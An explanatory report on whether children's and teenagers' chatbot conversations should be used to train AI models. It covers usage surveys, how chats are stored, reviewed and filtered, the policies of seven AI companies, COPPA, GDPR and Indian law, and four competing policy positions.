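# Should conversations with minors be used to train future AI models?

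## How a child's conversation becomes training data

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini runs on a language model, a program that produces text one word at a time by estimating which word is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these estimates. Companies take training text from the public internet and from commercial partners, and many also use people's conversations with their chatbots. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief (King and Saade, 2026), reports that six major US developers all train on these conversations by default. Some of the users are minors, both children under 13 and teenagers from 13 to 17.

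### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The best recent figures are American, but they differ. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Two-thirds had used a chatbot: 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15, and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Common Sense, an advocacy group for children's online safety, published another survey, of 1,211 minors, in October. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 in that survey had used one, and gives figures of 36% at age 9 and 73% at age 13. The October results seem to count use in free time, which may explain part of the gap, since 44% of the young AI users in the March survey used it on a school device.

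Other surveys give a wider range of estimates. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents, found that 64% of US teenagers used chatbots in autumn 2025. The highest figure comes from the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, which found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used them, as Rhitu Chatterjee reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

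Young AI users in the Common Sense survey most often used AI for fun (89%) and schoolwork (85%), but 57% had also asked about their health or body. Another 37% of users, or about 32% of everyone surveyed, had discussed feelings or personal problems. Among users aged 9 to 12, the share was 29%. Pew found that only 12% of teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Both numbers may be right, because "discussing your feelings or personal problems" probably includes a lot that a teenager would not call emotional support. Even 12% of US teenagers is more than two million people.

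### One message, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a 12-year-old girl opens a chatbot and types, "my brother callum hit a kid at school again and mom cries every night and i cant eat. can u do my volcano worksheet its due tmrw." Most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, so she gave a false birth year when she signed up.

The app sends her text to the company's servers, and the model computes a reply, which appears on her screen. So far, her message has not changed the model's weights. If the chatbot has a memory feature, it may store a note about her brother and use it next week, but the note affects only her own chats.

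The company also saves the exchange. Google, for example, collects prompts, replies, device identifiers, a general location and the intermediate steps the model computes before answering, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and it keeps chats for 72 hours even when the user has switched saving off. Under a March 2025 version of the notice, saving was off by default for users under 18 and on by default for adults. The girl's false birth year would have put her among the adults.

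Software scans the exchange for danger. A safety classifier, a separate model that assigns labels, might give "i cant eat" a high score for an eating disorder, or might label it as ordinary upset. A high score can have consequences outside the system. In a limited set of high-risk situations, OpenAI alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI does not verify ages, but it estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the kinds of question they ask, and moves users it judges to be minors into the teen version. The volcano worksheet might therefore identify her as a minor, but she would still be placed in a product for ages 13 to 17.

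A person may then read the conversation. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open chats to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters, and also to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Google passes a subset of chats to reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors. They judge whether the reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. It disconnects a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it. This removes the girl's account details, but the text still mentions Callum unless a person or software removes him.

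The company then selects which conversations to train on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT conversations are eligible unless the user opts out, and a parent may control the setting on a linked teen account. Feedback is an exception to the opt-out. If the girl gives the volcano answer a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the parts about her brother and mother, even if she has opted out. Google's rule is wider in one respect, because the company collects up to the last 24 hours of a user's chats as context when she sends feedback with saving switched off.

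Companies filter data before training on it. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, removes the link to the user's ID and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. Outsiders cannot check how well this filtering works. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who co-wrote the policy brief, complained of "very little transparency" about what companies remove.

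Thorough cleaning can be laborious. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers collected 253 conversation logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21 who used Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. They removed identifying details from all the logs by hand, and some conversations took up to 40 minutes just to read. ChatGPT's users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That is too many to clean by hand, so software has to do it. Software can miss details such as a brother's name written in lower case in the middle of a run-on sentence.

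ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces a clause in which OpenAI promises to delete data from a child under 13 if it learns that it has collected any. The clause should cover this 12-year-old's conversation, but OpenAI would first have to learn that she is under 13, which it can't determine from an estimate that she is under 18.

If the conversation gets through, it joins a training set. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives a simple account of training, in which the model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned", and guesses the next word. Training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make good guesses more likely, and repeats this across millions of sentences. OpenAI stresses that the weights are not stored copies of the text, although models can reproduce some passages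 they were trained on, which researchers call memorization. The company releases the new weights in a later version of the model, and everyone who uses that version gets them.

### Four different uses

A company can do at least four things with the girl's conversation, and only one of them directly changes the chatbot that strangers will later talk to. Public debate tends to call all of these uses "training" or, more vaguely, "improvement".

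A company can train a general model on the girl's conversation in two ways. The first is to train on the raw text, so that the model learns to predict the girl's own words. After "my brother", the model becomes slightly more likely to predict "callum", and the same happens with everything else she wrote. The second is to train on ratings of replies. A reviewer marks one answer as better than another, or writes a better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely when a similar message comes in. Google's reviewers do this second kind of work. The girl's words still serve as the prompt, but training does not push the model to reproduce them. Both methods change the general model, though a parent might reasonably worry more about training on the raw text.

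A child's conversation can be used to train a safety classifier, which is a separate model from the chatbot. The classifier outputs a label or a score, so nobody can chat with it and it cannot write out the child's message. It still affects strangers, because it runs on their conversations too and can trigger a block or an alert. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat for safety review, Anthropic may use the chat to train models for its safety team, even if the user has declined ordinary training. A classifier can also influence a general model, since developers can use it to filter that model's training text or to score its replies during training.

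Evaluation does not change a model's weights. Engineers run a child's message through a model they have already built and grade the reply. The company may use the grades to choose which version to release, in which case the message indirectly affects which model other people use without being used to train it.

Statistical analysis is even further removed from training, since it can lead a company to redesign a product but doesn't train a chatbot. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study in which its economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations. According to United Nations University, software removed personal information before AI models sorted the messages by topic, and the researchers could obtain results only for groups of 100 or more users. They also excluded users OpenAI knew to be under 18.

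Companies often list the four uses together. OpenAI tells business customers who choose to share data that it will use the data to find usage patterns, measure quality, and inform later evaluation and training. A customer who agrees to share data agrees to nearly all of these uses at once.

### Why a conversation is unlike a web page

Children already appear often in public web text. King and Saade describe MegaFace, a database of more than four million facial images that University of Washington researchers built to train face recognition, partly from old pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019 *New York Times* reporters traced some of the images to parents who had posted photos of their own children and did not know about the later use. So chats and web pages differ partly in degree.

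Still, those parents had published something, while the girl was writing to a chatbot with no audience in mind. She may have known in a general way that the company could use her words. In the Common Sense survey, 71% of minors correctly said that chatbots might train on what people tell them, though most of those chose "probably true" over "definitely true". But a child who can answer that question in a survey may not think about it at ten at night with a worksheet due.

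Unlike a forum post, which records one moment, a chat history can also cover most of a teenager's time in secondary school. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she had used chatbots since eighth grade. Arjun Sharda, 15, described repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after a chemistry test.

Emotional content often comes with a mundane request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of 202,590 conversations that 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated, classes a conversation as "expressive" when it joins a personal disclosure to a concrete request. Over three years such conversations grew to a fifth or more of use. That figure is for users in those four countries, not for minors, but the girl's message fits the category. A filter that kept homework and dropped distress would have to keep part of her message and delete the rest.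 King and Saade think chats may expose far more of a person's emotional life than a search history does, partly because chatbots draw out more by imitating human conversation and flattering the user.

The conversation also describes Callum and the classmate he hit, neither of whom agreed to its use. The girl's mother could perhaps give permission for both her children, but she has no authority over the classmate, whose parents will never hear of the conversation.

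### The lines at 13, 16 and 18

Chatbots set 13 as their minimum age mainly because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US federal law that governs the personal information online services collect from children under 13. The law gives parents no control over the information collected from children who are 13 or older.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a young person can consent alone to an online service's use of their data from age 16, and member states may lower that age to 13. This rule applies only where a company relies on consent. For training, OpenAI and Google both rely mainly on another legal ground, "legitimate interests", so the age limit may affect training less than it first appears to. Legitimate interests allows a company to use personal data without consent if the person's own interests do not outweigh the company's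 reasons. Under the regulation, that weighing calls for particular care when the person is a child.

A person becomes an adult at 18 in most legal systems and can usually make a binding contract alone. Companies also set many of their own age limits at 18, including the upper limit of ChatGPT for Teens. Because the 12-year-old girl gave a false birth year, the system treats her as older than all three age thresholds until it estimates otherwise.

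### Four positions

People hold four competing positions on what a company may do with a conversation like hers. Under the first, the company may train on it by default, as long as the family can opt out. Under the second, the company may train on it only if a parent has consented specifically to training, and permission to use the chatbot is not enough. Under the third, the company may never train on it, no matter who consents. Under the fourth, the company may use it only for child safety, for example to train a classifier that detects self-harm, and not to train general models.

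## Position one: train by default and let families opt out

Under the first position, a company treats teenagers' conversations much like adults' and trains on them unless someone in the family opts out. The position mostly concerns ages 13 to 17, because COPPA restricts what companies may do with younger children's data. Companies that follow this practice are easier to find than people who defend it for teenagers in particular, so most of the case for it comes from companies' arguments about their users in general.

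### Why train on teenagers at all

The usual argument is that training on conversations improves models. OpenAI says conversations expose its models to "real-world problems and data", which makes them more accurate, more capable and safer. Google gives a similar reason when it explains its legal grounds for using Gemini chats in Europe. This is plausible because, unlike the finished text on a web page, a conversation records what someone wanted and whether she had to ask again because the first answer was useless. But both companies are describing users in general, and separate evidence is needed to show whether training on teenagers' conversations makes models safer for teenagers.

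Teenagers also use the same product as adults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the help page for its under-18 version, describes it as "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and protections. If OpenAI left out conversations with everyone under 18, it would tune the model on adults' conversations and then use it to answer 15-year-olds, who write differently and ask about different things, such as homework.

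Microsoft comes closest to arguing for representation directly. It argues that its models will better understand regional languages, cultural references and trending topics if they learn from more diverse conversations. The same reasoning would seem to cover teenage slang. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) makes a related case that models need varied data to be built for Europeans and not merely available to them. Yet neither company extends the argument to minors. Microsoft does not train Copilot, its chatbot, on the conversations of signed-in users under 18, and Meta leaves out public data from the accounts of under-18s in the EU.

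Training by default could also give companies a larger and more representative sample than asking first, because teenagers who volunteer may differ from those who don't. This is a familiar worry about volunteer samples, though none of these companies seems to raise it publicly about teenagers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers often write to a chatbot about distress. If companies had to ask first, perhaps 10% of the other 900 would agree, but only 2% of the distressed group, who have more to hide. The training set would then contain 92 teenagers, 2 of them from the distressed group, which is about 2% instead of the true 10%. If companies trained by default, and 10% of the 900 and 40% of the distressed group opted out, 870 teenagers would remain, 60 of them distressed, or about 7%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument, and even in this example the default sample underrepresents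 distressed teenagers.

A company could correct some of the distortion by giving more weight to conversations from the under-represented group, but this works badly when two teenagers have to represent a hundred. The company could also recruit and pay teenagers to take part, which would cost more and skew the data in its own way.

However, companies already accept large gaps in their training data. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless those customers opt in. Microsoft excludes users who aren't signed in and everyone in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam and mainland China. These gaps make it harder to argue that a company couldn't manage with the data families volunteer, though they don't prove that teenagers' data is worthless.

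### What six companies' policies disclose

Outsiders cannot inspect the training sets, so researchers have had to rely on what companies publish. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

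The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the policies that appeared during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This gave them 28 documents, mostly in their May 2025 versions. They then labeled passages using a fixed scheme covering what data the company collects, how long it keeps the data, whom it shares them with and what it leaves out. Most of the labels came from California's main privacy law, some came from the GDPR, and the researchers added some new ones for AI training. They did the labeling by hand because they did not trust language models to be accurate, and a different team member checked each person's work.

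They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, and that four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also appear to include chats from children under 18. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, and Microsoft accepts teenagers but excludes their chats from training.

The evidence for the four is uneven. Google disclosed that it would train on teenagers' chats, but only if the teenager opted in. King and colleagues found no statement about minors from the other three. They reasoned that a company that admits users from 13 and describes no special treatment for them probably handles their chats like everyone else's. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. King and colleagues write that Amazon admits users from 13, but their summary table lists it as not allowing accounts for minors. Amazon's written policies also did not mention AI training, so the researchers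 relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using interactions to improve "services, including AI models".

So the figure of four combines one company with an opt-in and three companies that had not explained what they do. A company might filter out minors' chats without announcing it, or announce a filter that works badly, and a study of policies would not detect either problem. King and colleagues acknowledge that policies change often and that they did not collect every document. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the university's own summary, overstates the finding by describing most developers as "not taking steps to remove children's input". The study found only that they didn't describe any such steps.

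Still, the researchers guessed correctly in the one case that outsiders can now check. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists a training setting for teenagers' accounts that is on by default.

### Current practice at seven companies

Companies' training policies for adults are similar. A 2026 study by the law professor Christakis found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all train on consumer chats by default and let users opt out (*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*). The companies differ much more over minors, and several disclose very little.

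Meta's position on minors is unclear. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data but does not mention age. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although Meta promised not to use deleted conversations in future training. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes one of its supervision tools, a list of up to ten topics, such as health, that a teenager asked about in the past week. The list does not let parents keep those conversations out of training.

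xAI, which makes Grok, is no clearer. An early 2026 version of xAI's *Terms of Service*, since replaced, set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission up to 17. That permission covered use of the service, and a parent who gave it might not have thought about training. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* adds that Grok has only minimal means of telling whether a user is a teenager.

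The table gives companies' published positions as of late 2026. The entries for Anthropic and Amazon, and Meta's minimum age, come from the 2025 Stanford study. "Unknown" means the company has not clearly disclosed the answer in the documents cited here.

| Company and chatbot | Minimum age | Does it train on minors' chats? | Default for minors | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 13 | Yes | On | A linked parent; without a link, the teenager |
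| Google, Gemini | 13 or the local age; younger if a parent allows it | From 13, if the teenager saves activity; under 13, saving is unavailable | Probably off from 13 | The teenager |
| Meta, Meta AI | 13 | Unknown | Unknown; on for users in general | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Copilot | 13, higher in some countries | No, if the user is signed in as under 18 | Off | Nobody |
| Anthropic, Claude (King and colleagues) | 18 | No minors allowed, but no age check at sign-up | No setting for minors; on for adults | The account holder |
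| Amazon, Nova (King and colleagues) | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI, Grok | 13, with a parent's permission up to 17 | Unknown | Unknown; on for users in general | Unknown for minors |

Google's entry is an inference from its March 2025 notice, under which saving was off by default for under-18s. Google's current help page states only that the setting, now called Keep Activity, is on by default for people 18 or over. The default for teenagers is therefore probably still off, but Google no longer says so there.

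Turning the setting on also doesn't necessarily show that a teenager wants to contribute to training. Keep Activity also controls whether Gemini saves chats, and without it Google disconnects Gemini from Maps, YouTube, Drive and Spotify. Christakis objects to this trade-off for users of any age, because people keep the setting on so they can return to old conversations. A 16-year-old who turns it on to save revision notes has also agreed to training. If Google published an opt-in rate for teenagers, it would combine those who wanted to contribute to training with those who only wanted the other features.

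For younger children, Google requires a parent to enable Gemini and does not offer Keep Activity. But it invites these children to mark bad responses, and its general rules allow it to train on chats that users send with feedback. Google does not make clear whether that exception applies to younger children.

A false birth year defeats the exclusions at Microsoft and Anthropic too, unless their systems notice it.

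### The setting in ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers homework help, safety protections and parental alerts, and lists "treat teens like teens" among the company's commitments. It does not discuss model training.

In its instructions for parental controls, OpenAI lists the default for the switch "Improve the model for everyone" as "Enabled". A parent can reach the switch only after linking accounts with the teenager. Either of them sends an invitation, the other accepts it, and the parent then finds the teenager's name in the settings. From then on, the teenager can see the switch but cannot change it.

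Linking accounts is optional, and the instructions describe the defaults only for linked accounts. The usual opt-out rule presumably applies to unlinked accounts, since OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* extends it to both free and paid personal plans. So a teenager's chats are very probably available for training whether or not a parent has linked an account, and linking changes who controls the training setting. OpenAI treats teenagers differently from adults in what the chatbot will discuss with them, but apparently not in whether their chats are used for training by default.

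Turning the switch off keeps new conversations out of training but does not remove earlier ones from models that OpenAI has already trained. OpenAI also warns that some changes to parental controls take time or leave existing conversations under their old settings. The switch does not let the parent see what the teenager writes.

When a parent's and a teenager's accounts are linked, letting families opt out means letting the parent decide. This can work against a teenager who wants more privacy than her parent does. If a 16-year-old objects to training but her father leaves it on, she can't turn it off herself. She can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI will notify her father, and he will stop receiving safety alerts about self-harm. She might also be able to use Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not train on, if her account has it.

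OpenAI leaves several practical questions open in these documents:

- If a teenager has already opted out, does linking to a parent turn training back on?
- If a parent has opted out and the teenager then unlinks, does the setting stay off?
- When a teenager rates an answer, does OpenAI's feedback exception override the parent's choice, as it overrides an adult's own?
- How many teenagers have a linked parent, and how many of those parents have turned training off?

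At 18, the parental link ends, the user takes control, and other account settings stay as they were, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The training setting should therefore stay off if a parent turned it off and stay on if nobody changed it. OpenAI does not explain whether it treats conversations from before the birthday differently after it.

### Families who never see the switch

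The main objection to this position is that children's chats would be used for training when their families don't know they can opt out. Most people leave defaults alone, as King and colleagues point out, particularly when the setting controls something they can't see, such as where their data goes. A parent who wants to turn off training in ChatGPT has to know that parental controls exist, persuade a teenager to link accounts, and find one switch among eleven settings. A teenager without a linked parent has to find the switch alone. Most minors in the Common Sense survey knew that chatbots may train on chats, but knowing this doesn't mean they know where to opt out.

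The setting's wording may also make families less likely to opt out. King and colleagues call the phrase "Improve the model for everyone" guilt-shaming, since declining appears to let other people down. That term seems a little strong for a label in a settings menu. But a parent skimming the list could easily mistake it for a quality setting, and would have to read the description to learn that it concerns her child's conversations.

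Common Sense Media makes the same complaint about school accounts in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. It criticises Google for introducing a setting that uses saved activity and location to personalise recommendations, and for leaving it on for under-18s unless someone opts out, though this setting does not necessarily involve training. King and colleagues would rule out such defaults for minors and would have the law require companies to ask users of any age before training on their chats.

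OpenAI's reply, so far as it has given one, is that families can choose. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes the controls as "optional and flexible so families can choose what works best for them". An optional setting helps only the parents who look for it, and the objection is about those who don't.

A better reply is that any default will apply to people who never check the setting. If training were off by default, families who would gladly have contributed would be left out, and teenagers in general might get a slightly worse model. Someone has to choose a default, and an opt-out at least lets families with strong views act on them.

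A company that misses conversations a willing family would have shared can ask again and collect new ones next month, but once it has trained on conversations a family would have refused to share, it can't easily remove their influence from the model. The family also can't judge how much risk it has run because, as King and colleagues note, it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data. For teenagers, this seems a good reason to leave training off by default unless the benefit of their data turns out to be large.

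A company could also require an answer instead of relying on a default. OpenAI already shows new teenage users an introduction to the product's learning and safety features. It could ask about training there, with neither answer selected in advance, and ask parents the same question when they link accounts. Far more families would see the question than ever open the settings menu, so the sample should be larger and less skewed than under a hidden opt-in. It would still be imperfect, and many people would tap through without reading. If most families said no, that would suggest that the present default works mainly because people haven't noticed it.

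## Position two: train only with a parent's specific consent

Under this position, a company may train on a minor's conversations only after a parent has specifically agreed to training. US law already requires something like this for children under 13, but only when a company shares their data with another company for AI training. It requires much less when a company trains its own model, and federal law gives parents no such control over teenagers' data.

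### Why a parent might agree to one and not the other

A parent who lets a 10-year-old use a homework chatbot has presumably decided that the help is worth the risks. Training on the child's conversations has different benefits and risks. The child gets her answer whether or not the company later trains on her question, and most of any improvement goes to the company and its future users. The risks also last longer, because closing the account doesn't undo the training. So a parent can want the service and refuse the training without contradiction. If a company asks about both in a single question, a yes shows only that the parent wanted the service.

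Purpose limitation, a general principle of privacy law, supports asking parents separately about training. Under it, a company that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Explaining fractions to a child and building a commercial model seem different enough to need different permissions, though a company might reply that it has to build the model to get better at explaining fractions.

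Asking for consent also has an advantage over a ban, which would stop companies from using recordings that parents want to contribute. A mother whose daughter stammers, for example, may be glad to contribute recordings to help voice assistants understand children who stammer.

The main drawback is that fewer families would take part, and those who did might be unusual, as in the earlier example of distressed teenagers who rarely volunteer. Parents would also get more consent requests. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the US consumer protection agency, consulted on a separate consent rule, some opponents warned of "consent fatigue" and others thought the rule would hinder independent research.

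### How COPPA works, step by step

Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the FTC's Rule took effect in April 2000. Under the Rule, a chat counts as personal information if the company can link it to the child, such as through her account or device. Since the latest amendments, voiceprints and facial templates also count, as the law firm Akin explains in *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025). This change matters for talking toys and voice assistants.

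A company must comply with COPPA if its service is directed to children under 13. To decide whether it is, the FTC considers all the evidence, including the service's subject matter, its marketing plans and what the company has told customers or investors. The FTC may also look at user reviews and the ages of people on similar services, although it accepts that such evidence may deserve little weight. A service that is directed to children but doesn't have them as its main audience may ask users their age first and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13, as long as the question doesn't start from a preset age or encourage lying.

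A general-audience service such as ChatGPT has to comply with COPPA only when the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. The FTC says such a company has no duty to investigate its users' ages. COPPA therefore probably doesn't protect the 12-year-old with the false birth year until the company learns her age. It is less clear whether a company "knows" a child's age when she has typed it into a chat that only software has processed.

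**What the company must tell parents.** The company must send the parent a direct notice and post a fuller one online. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary, the company must now state in the direct notice how it will use the data, which third parties or kinds of third party will receive it, and why. The online notice must identify those third parties by both name and category, and include the company's policy on how long it keeps children's data.

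**How the parent consents.** With a few exceptions, the company needs verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. It can use any method "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | What the parent does | Can it cover sharing with third parties? |
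|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Uses a card or payment system that notifies the account holder of each transaction | Yes |
| Signed form | Signs a form and returns it by post, fax or scan | Yes |
| Call | Speaks to trained staff by phone or video | Yes |
| Knowledge questions | Answers multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't reasonably answer | Yes |
| Face match | Submits photo identification and a live picture of their face, which trained staff compare | Yes |
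| Email or text message | Replies to a message, after which the company takes a further step to confirm | No |

Companies used to have to charge the card, even if they refunded the money. One industry group that certifies compliance told the FTC that parents used this method at most 11% of the time when it was offered. The FTC dropped the requirement to charge the card, hoping more parents would use one. The same group warned that children increasingly have their own debit cards, but the FTC found no data showing this for children under 13. A card or an ID check is better evidence that an adult responded than that the adult is the child's parent.

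After consenting, parents can still review or delete what the company has collected and stop any further collection or use. The company may keep the information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (Data Protection Report, 2025) lists an explicit ban on indefinite retention among the substantive changes in the 2025 amendments. A company therefore can't store every child's chats in case they become useful for training a future model. The FTC alleged that Amazon had done something similar with children's Alexa recordings.

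### The 2025 amendments and AI training

The FTC published the amended Rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Parents already had a right to allow collection and use while refusing disclosure to third parties, but in practice one consent could cover all three, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. A company must now get a separate verifiable consent for disclosure, unless it is "integral" to the service.

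The FTC treats a disclosure of data as integral to a service if the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, gave the example of a video game platform that has to send a brand some data to load the virtual world the brand built there. The FTC writes that giving a child's data to third parties for AI training, like giving it to them for advertising or in exchange for payment, is "not integral to the website or online service", so the company has to get the parent's consent first.

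The company may ask for this consent at sign-up or later, for example when a child first opens a feature that shares data. Either way, the parent must consent through a separate action from agreeing to collection and use, and consent obtained through a misleading screen doesn't count. The company also may not shut a child out because her parent refused. The FTC included this ban in its draft but removed it, explaining that the existing Rule already had this effect and that the agency had said so in 1999.

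This is position two in almost every respect, but it has two weak points. The statement about AI is in the commentary that the FTC published with the Rule, and the Rule itself mentions only disclosures that aren't integral to the service. A tutoring company could argue in court that sharing chats for training is integral because its service depends on models that learn from pupils. The commentary would count heavily against the company, but it would not bind a court as the Rule would.

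The Rule also defines disclosure as the release of personal information "in identifiable form". A company that removes names and account details before it sends chats to a model developer could claim it has disclosed nothing. That claim would depend on how well the company had cleaned the text. A chat that mentions a brother called Callum and his trouble at school may identify a family even without account details.

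### When a company trains its own model

COPPA requires separate parental consent only when data goes to a third party. When a company trains its own model on chats it collected, the training counts as a "use" rather than a disclosure. The company can therefore get a single consent from the parent for collection and use, without specific consent to training. A parent who wants the service but objects to the training may have to accept both or do without.

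Other parts of COPPA still restrict the company:

- It must describe the training in its notice to parents. A company that started training only after families had signed up would need fresh consent if this was a material change, as it surely would be.
- It must delete the chats once it no longer needs them for the purposes it stated. A company could try to weaken this limit by listing "improving our models" as one of those purposes from the start.
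- It may not make a child hand over more information than an activity reasonably requires. This probably has little effect on training, because the company reuses messages that the child had to send anyway.

Treating disclosure more strictly makes some sense, because a second company then holds a copy of the chats and may lose or misuse them. But a parent might have other objections to training, such as that a model could repeat a child's words to strangers, and those apply whichever company trains the model.

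The distinction also favours large companies. The biggest chatbot companies build their own models, so they can train on their users' chats without involving a third party. A small company that rents its model from one of them needs a parent's separate consent before it can share chats for training. Google does not appear to take full advantage of this. It doesn't offer children under 13 the setting that makes chats available for training, though COPPA's separate-consent requirement doesn't prevent it from doing so.

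Whether a contractor counts as a third party is less clear. The Rule excludes companies that provide "support for the internal operations" of the service, a list of activities that includes keeping the service running and secure. An app that hires a contractor to adjust the app's own model might call the work maintenance, but it would struggle to argue this if the contractor were building a new product for sale.

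### A homework app for 10-year-olds

Suppose a small company runs a homework app for 10-year-olds and rents the language model behind it from an outside developer. The app is directed to children, so COPPA applies whether or not the company knows a particular user's age. The company must notify a parent and get their consent before a child types anything.

A girl asks an app how to divide fractions, and the app sends her question to the model developer's servers, where the model computes an answer. The app's company can't provide this help without sending the question, so it doesn't need separate consent to send it, but it must mention the developer in its notices.

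The developer then offers the company a discount if it may keep the chats and train on them. *Top 5 impacts of the new COPPA Rule* (2025), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a company should first check whether an existing exception covers a disclosure like this, such as the one for internal operations. If none does, the company should check whether the disclosure is integral to the service. Training another company's general model fails both tests, so the homework company has to ask each parent for separate consent. It can't use the text-message method, because the data is going to a third party. If a parent says no, the child can still use the app, but the company has to keep her chats out of the developer's training.

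A year later the company downloads an open model, runs it on its own servers and trains it on the children's chats, so a third party is no longer involved. The company can describe the training in its notice to new families and get one consent for both the service and the training, including by text message. Existing families would need to consent again, but the company could still cover both in one request.

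Suppose 900 of 1,000 parents want the app, and 300 of those 900 would also agree to training. If the company shares chats with the developer, it must ask about training separately. The developer can then train on at most 300 children's chats, and the other 600 children still get homework help. If the company trains its own model, it can ask parents to accept the app and training together. If 50 of the 600 reluctant parents give up the app, the company trains on 850 children's chats, including those of 550 children whose parents would have refused a separate request.

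The consent requirement may be different if a school provides the app. The FTC postponed new rules for schools and kept its existing guidance, which lets a school consent in place of parents for educational purposes but not for other commercial ones. A school could probably consent to the homework help, but not to training a model that the company intends to sell elsewhere.

### Teenagers in Europe, India and the US states

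COPPA's protection ends on a child's thirteenth birthday. Some laws elsewhere require consent for older minors, but they differ on whether the parent or the teenager should give it.

In the European Union, Article 8 of the GDPR lets young people consent alone from age 16, unless their country sets a lower age. Germany and Ireland kept 16, while France chose 15, Italy 14 and Belgium 13. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that this has happened. Consent must also be specific to a purpose, so agreeing to use a chatbot would not cover training. A company that relied on consent would need a parent's permission to train on a 14-year-old's chats in Germany, but could ask a 14-year-old in Italy directly.

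Companies can avoid Article 8 by relying on legitimate interests instead of consent, as OpenAI and Google mainly do. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this ground can support AI development if the company passes a case-by-case test. The family then has a right to object, much as under position one.

India's law is stricter. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child and requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes a child's personal data, with some exemptions, such as those for schools and health services. Consent must be specific to a stated purpose, and the Act has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. Rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare, after which they will have to check the parent's age and identity against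 reliable records or through an authorised digital token. Training on a 17-year-old's chats in India will then require a parent's consent, unless an exemption applies. The Act exempts some research and statistical work that doesn't lead to decisions about particular people, and an AI company may well argue that training qualifies.

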